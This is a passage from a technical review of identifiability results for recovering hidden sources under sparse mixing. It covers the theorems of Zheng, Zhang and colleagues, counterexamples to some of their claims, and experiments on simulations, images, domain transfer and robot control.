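Each row of the Jacobian is a point whose coordinates are one observed variable's sensitivities to the sources. After a suitable rescaling of the sources, the absolute values in each row must add up to at most 1. For two sources, this confines the points to a diamond. The condition of sufficiently diverse influence requires the points to spread widely enough that the shape they enclose contains the largest ellipse that fits in the diamond, which is a circle. With more sources, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid. A further technical requirement limits where the two shapes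 may touch.

Eight observations whose sensitivities to two sources are (±0.9, ±0.1) and (±0.1, ±0.9) meet this condition. Structural sparsity fails for both sources, because each one influences every observation.

The estimation method now maximizes the volume of the fitted model's Jacobian while keeping the absolute values in each row below a fixed limit, instead of counting nonzero entries. Mixing the sources would either reduce the volume or push some row over the limit. The method therefore relies on the size and sign of the influences, which the support of the Jacobian leaves out.

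## Partly sparse mixing and the experimental evidence

One source, such as a loud speaker among several, can break structural sparsity for all the others. Zheng and Zhang handle this case by combining the condition with an auxiliary variable u. Only the sources that cause the violation have to change with u, and the rest have to satisfy structural sparsity only among themselves.

### Changing and unchanging sources

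The unchanging sources have the same distribution for every value of u, and they are independent of one another and of the changing sources. The joint distribution of the changing sources varies with u, and they may depend on one another. For example, if the microphones record several sessions and only the loud speaker's typical volume differs between them, she is a changing source and the other speakers are unchanging.

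Four theorems state what can be recovered when n_D of the sources change. The example column is for ten sources, two of which change.

| Theorem | Further assumption | Values of u | Example | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | none | n_D + 1 | 3 | the changing sources as a block |
| 4.2 | structural sparsity among the unchanging sources | n_D + 1 | 3 | also each unchanging source |
| 4.3 | as in 4.2, and the changing sources form groups that are independent given u | 2n_D + 1 | 5 | each unchanging source, and each group as a block |
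| 4.4 | as in 4.2, and the changing sources are all independent given u | 2n_D + 1 | 5 | every source |

The older methods need 21 values here. The difference shrinks as more sources change, and if all ten change, Theorem 4.4 also needs 21 values. The proofs also assume that the fitted model has the correct number of changing sources, which an analyst would have to know or guess.

The count of n_D + 1 comes from a system of linear equations. Let qⱼ be the log density of the changing sources at the value uⱼ minus their log density at a baseline value. The true and fitted models must agree on this difference, because the subtraction removes both the unchanging sources and the Jacobian determinant. Moving a fitted unchanging source ŝₖ leaves the fitted side as it was, so

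0 = Σ (∂qⱼ/∂sᵢ) · (∂sᵢ/∂ŝₖ), summed over the changing sources i.

Each value of u other than the baseline gives one such equation. With n_D linearly independent equations for n_D unknown derivatives, all the derivatives must be zero. The true changing sources then depend only on the fitted changing sources.

The fitted unchanging sources could still be mixed with the changing ones. Suppose two unchanging sources are standard Gaussian and the model rotates the pair by an angle that depends on the loud speaker's volume. The rotated pair has the same distribution at every volume, so this false model fits every session. Zheng and Zhang exclude such models by assuming that there are two values of u at which every event has different probabilities, except events that involve only the unchanging sources.

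As printed, that assumption cannot hold for continuous sources. Suppose the loud speaker's volume v ranges from 0 to 1, with density 1 in one session and density 2v in another. It then lies between 0.25 and 0.75 half of the time in both sessions. Any two continuous distributions have events like this, with the same probability under both.

Theorem 4.2 does not need the assumption. Structural sparsity and the no-cancellation premise already rule out mixing among the unchanging sources, so each fitted unchanging source is a function of one true unchanging source and perhaps of the changing ones. Since the fitted source is independent of the changing sources, it must have the same distribution whatever values they take. Only one increasing function maps a given distribution to another, so the function cannot vary with the changing sources.

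### Using sparsity to save values of u

*Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) allows all the sources to change with u and uses sparse mixing to reduce the number of values of u needed to identify them. Its theorem compares two non-overlapping groups of observations. If d sources reach one group but not the other, 2d + 1 values of u are enough to identify each of those sources individually. With fewer values, the theorem guarantees only that they can be recovered as a block.

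In the three-source cycle, s1 is the only source that reaches x1 but not x2, so d = 1. The same holds for the other two sources, so three values of u are enough, where the older theorems require seven. When every source reaches every observation, 2n + 1 values are required again. A source that reaches every observation is never in one of these sets of d sources, so the reduced requirement does not apply to it.

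Li and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data with three random seeds. On one dataset, their sparse autoencoder reached a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.953 when the auxiliary variable u had two values and 0.971 when it had eight. The autoencoder of Khemakhem and colleagues, which uses u but no sparsity, reached 0.756 and 0.920. Without the sparsity penalty, the new method also lost accuracy as the number of values fell. With a single value, which amounts to having no auxiliary variable, the new method performed poorly with the penalty and worse without it.

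### What survives when full recovery fails

Structural sparsity can also fail when there is no auxiliary variable to make up for it. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026), Zheng and colleagues ask what can still be recovered. For any two groups of observations, the sources that reach them fall into three sets: those that reach both groups, those that reach only the first, and those that reach only the second. The main theorem keeps the no-cancellation premise and the choice of the sparsest model, but does not require structural sparsity or independent sources. It states that none of the three sets mixes with another, although sources within a set may remain mixed. Repeating the comparison for more groups would separate any two sources that reach different observations.

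The theorem claims too much, as the two-microphone mixture x1 = s1 + s2², x2 = s2 shows. Here s2 is shared and s1 is exclusive to x1. Let both be Gaussian, and consider a model with ŝ1 = s1 + s2 and ŝ2 = s2. It gives

x1 = ŝ1 − ŝ2 + ŝ2² and x2 = ŝ2.

This model has the same three nonzero positions as the true one and satisfies the no-cancellation premise, yet ŝ1 mixes the two voices. Only part of the theorem holds. The shared sources depend only on the fitted shared ones, and the two exclusive sets do not mix with each other, but a fitted exclusive source may contain shared sources.

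Requiring independent sources removes this example, because s1 + s2 and s2 are dependent. It also makes the sources identifiable whenever no two of them reach exactly the same observations. The steps of the 2022 proof that do not use structural sparsity allow the fitted partner of s2 to enter s1 only if O₁, the set of observations that s1 reaches, lies inside O₂. One can therefore apply the argument about increasing functions to one source at a time, starting with those that have the largest sets. If two exclusive sources reach the same observations, however, a rotation by an angle that depends on a shared source is still possible.

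For the recovery of every source, the paper proposes a condition called sufficient diversity. Each source k needs a set of observations that fits at least one of these descriptions:

1. Only source k reaches a particular observation in the set and none of the others.
2. Only source k misses a particular observation in the set and reaches all of the others.
3. Only source k reaches every observation in the set.

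In the first two cases, every source must also reach at least one observation in the set. The third case is structural sparsity. Each case implies that no other source reaches the same observations as k, so if the sources are independent, the argument above supports the paper's conclusion.

The two-microphone mixture meets the new condition because s1 is the only source that reaches x1 but not x2, and s2 is the only source that reaches x2. But the result now depends even more on the no-cancellation premise. The triangular construction, started from x1, also gives a model with independent sources and three nonzero positions, and only that premise excludes it.

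### Recovery in simulations

In their 2022 simulations, Zheng and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of Gaussian sources and computed each observed variable with a small neural network that received only the sources meant to influence that variable. They then fitted a volume-preserving flow, a neural network that is invertible by design and whose Jacobian determinant is always 1. Training maximized the likelihood of the data minus a sparsity penalty. Averaged over ten random seeds, the model's MCC was higher than a baseline's and stayed stable as the number of sources grew, while the baseline's fell.

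The baseline used different data, generated by a mixing function with no imposed structure. The comparison therefore shows that structured mixtures are easier to separate than unstructured ones, but not how much the penalty contributes. Zheng and colleagues say the structured data also meet further constraints, such as a Jacobian determinant that factors by source, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of structural sparsity.

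The penalty in the theorem is also the number of nonzero positions in the Jacobian of the mixing function, whereas the 2022 penalty is the sum of the absolute values in the Jacobian of its inverse. A sparse function can have a dense inverse. For example, the Jacobian of the nonlinear three-source cycle has six nonzero positions out of nine, but in the Jacobian of its inverse all nine are nonzero. Penalizing the inverse therefore does not directly favor this sparse mixing function.

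In 2023, Zheng and Zhang used 2,000 samples, 20 seeds and twice as many observations as sources. Because the flow needs equal input and output dimensions, they filled the missing source dimensions with Gaussian noise. One dataset satisfied structural sparsity throughout. In another, half of the sources changed with u and could influence every observation, and u took the minimum number of values that Theorem 4.4 requires. Both datasets gave a higher MCC than an unstructured baseline for every number of sources tested, but the baseline again used different data.

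When u was available, the penalty acted on the Jacobian of the mixing function, as the theory requires. The runs without u reused the 2022 objective. Zheng and Zhang also replaced the sum of absolute values with a penalty that levels off for large entries, which brings it closer to counting the nonzero entries. They chose this penalty by comparing MCC scores, which can be computed only when the true sources are known.

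The 2026 experiments in *Diverse Dictionary Learning* include the missing comparison, in which the data stay the same and only the weight of the penalty changes. The model is a variational autoencoder trained on 10,000 samples, with the penalty on the mixing function's Jacobian. The table gives the average MCC:

| Number of sources | Diverse structure, with penalty | Diverse structure, no penalty | Fully dense structure |
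|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.46 |

The penalty raises the MCC by 0.11 to 0.15, about a third of the gap between the diverse and the dense data. The other two thirds of the gap exist without any penalty, which suggests that the earlier comparisons with unstructured data would overstate the penalty's effect. Even with the penalty, recovery falls well short of the perfect score that identifiability implies with unlimited data.

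Adding noise to the observations lowered the scores by about 0.01 at most. An older regularizer, the Hessian Penalty, did almost as well, with 0.83, 0.84 and 0.78. It penalizes any change that one source makes to another's effect, and it has no identifiability guarantee for such mixtures. Good scores at this scale are therefore weak evidence for the theorem in particular.

### Recovery from images

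Zheng and colleagues also trained their flow on 25,000 drawings of triangles that differed in rotation, width, height and gray level. They varied one fitted source at a time and matched the four sources to these properties by eye from the resulting images. They had sampled the properties from known distributions themselves, so they should have been able to compare the sources with the properties numerically.

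They took the result as a sign that their conditions may hold in practice, but the drawing process violates structural sparsity. Any pixel that changes with the triangle's width, height or rotation must lie inside the triangle for some values of that property, and there it also changes with the gray level. The condition therefore fails for three of the four sources, so the 2022 theorem does not explain why the flow separated them, if it did.

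Zheng and Zhang repeated the exercise with 60,000 triangles and with 240,000 handwritten digits from the EMNIST dataset. They kept the four fitted sources with the largest standard deviations, which they interpreted for the digits as line thickness, angle, upper width and height. Nobody knows the true sources of handwriting, so they could only judge the digit results by eye.

For the 2026 benchmarks, Zheng and colleagues used images with recorded properties, such as color, shape and viewpoint. They added a Jacobian penalty to three existing methods (FactorVAE, the diffusion model EncDiff and the adversarial network DisCo) and tested each on three datasets with three seeds. They used the FactorVAE score and the DCI disentanglement score to measure how well individual fitted sources matched individual properties.

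Of the 18 averages, 16 rose and two fell. The largest gain was in FactorVAE's DCI score on the Shapes3D dataset, which rose from 0.484 to 0.575. EncDiff's FactorVAE score on Cars3D fell from 0.779 to 0.756, and its DCI score on MPI3D fell from 0.676 to 0.667. The direction is fairly consistent, but the individual gains are uncertain because only one of the 16 is larger than the standard deviations of both averages. The largest gain, 0.091, is smaller than the original method's standard deviation of 0.120.

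The same benchmarks compared the Jacobian penalty with the more common practice of encouraging a sparse code, and the Jacobian penalty gave the higher average in 17 of the 18 comparisons. This supports the distinction between a sparse code and a sparse support, whether or not the identifiability theorem explains the gains.

### Domain transfer and robot control

A separate group, at Oregon State University, applied structural sparsity to domain transfer, the translation of one kind of data into another, in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026). The inputs correspond to the sources, except that they are observed. The analyst has samples of both inputs and outputs but does not know which belong together, so a network that only matches the two distributions may turn a handwritten 7 into a different digit.

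Under structural sparsity and the no-cancellation premise, the sparsest translation is correct up to order and rescaling. Because the input distributions are also known, only finitely many candidates remain. Each wrong candidate agrees with the true translation only on a set of inputs with probability zero, so one randomly chosen correct pair rules out all of them.

In their main digit experiment, Shrestha and colleagues translated handwritten digits into the same digits rotated by 90 degrees. With one correct pair, their method had an average error of 0.20. A method that used the label of every digit had an error of 0.35, and methods that used neither pairs nor labels had errors between 0.60 and 0.81. The task is an easy case for the theory because there is no mixing to undo, since each output pixel depends on only one input pixel.

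Translating sketches of shoes into rotated photographs took ten pairs. The perceptual error was 0.32, slightly worse than the 0.29 for the method with labels. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the extra pairs to imperfect optimization and to Jacobians that are only approximately sparse. In a further test, on gene activity and DNA accessibility in lung cancer cells, a single pair improved results meaningfully only when combined with the sparsity penalty. These experiments support using sparsity to choose between translations, but they do not test the recovery of hidden sources.

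Their other contribution is a cheaper penalty. Computing a full Jacobian for an image takes about one pass through the network per pixel, so they shift a few randomly chosen pixels together and measure how much the output changes. Let D be the number of pixels, S the number shifted together, and T the largest number of inputs that affect any one output. Counting the changed outputs and rescaling by D/S gives, on average, an estimate that never exceeds the true number of nonzero entries and falls short of it by at most a fraction

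(S − 1)(T − 1) / (2(D − 1)).

For a 128-by-128-pixel image with S = 10 and T = 100, the shortfall is under 3 percent. Training replaces the count with a sum of absolute changes, which the bound does not cover.

World action models are robot controllers that predict how a scene will develop and choose actions. Prediction requires the whole scene, but choosing how to stack two blocks does not depend on the tablecloth. *CausalWAM* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, including Yujia Zheng, 2026) therefore applies sparsity only to the Jacobian of the actions with respect to the hidden variables. It proves that, under a version of the no-cancellation premise, the fitted variables behind the actions contain all the true causes of those actions and nothing else. The causes may remain mixed with one another and may be statistically dependent on the rest of the scene.

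Cheng and colleagues add a penalty on how widely a robot controller spreads its attention over pieces of the image and the instructions, as a stand-in for the Jacobian. They report a higher overall success rate with the penalty than without it in two simulated benchmarks and on a real robot arm. The default controller also keeps its original dense connection to the actions, so irrelevant parts of the scene can still influence them. The results therefore show that sparse attention can help control, but the theorem's guarantee applies to a stricter model than the one on the robot.
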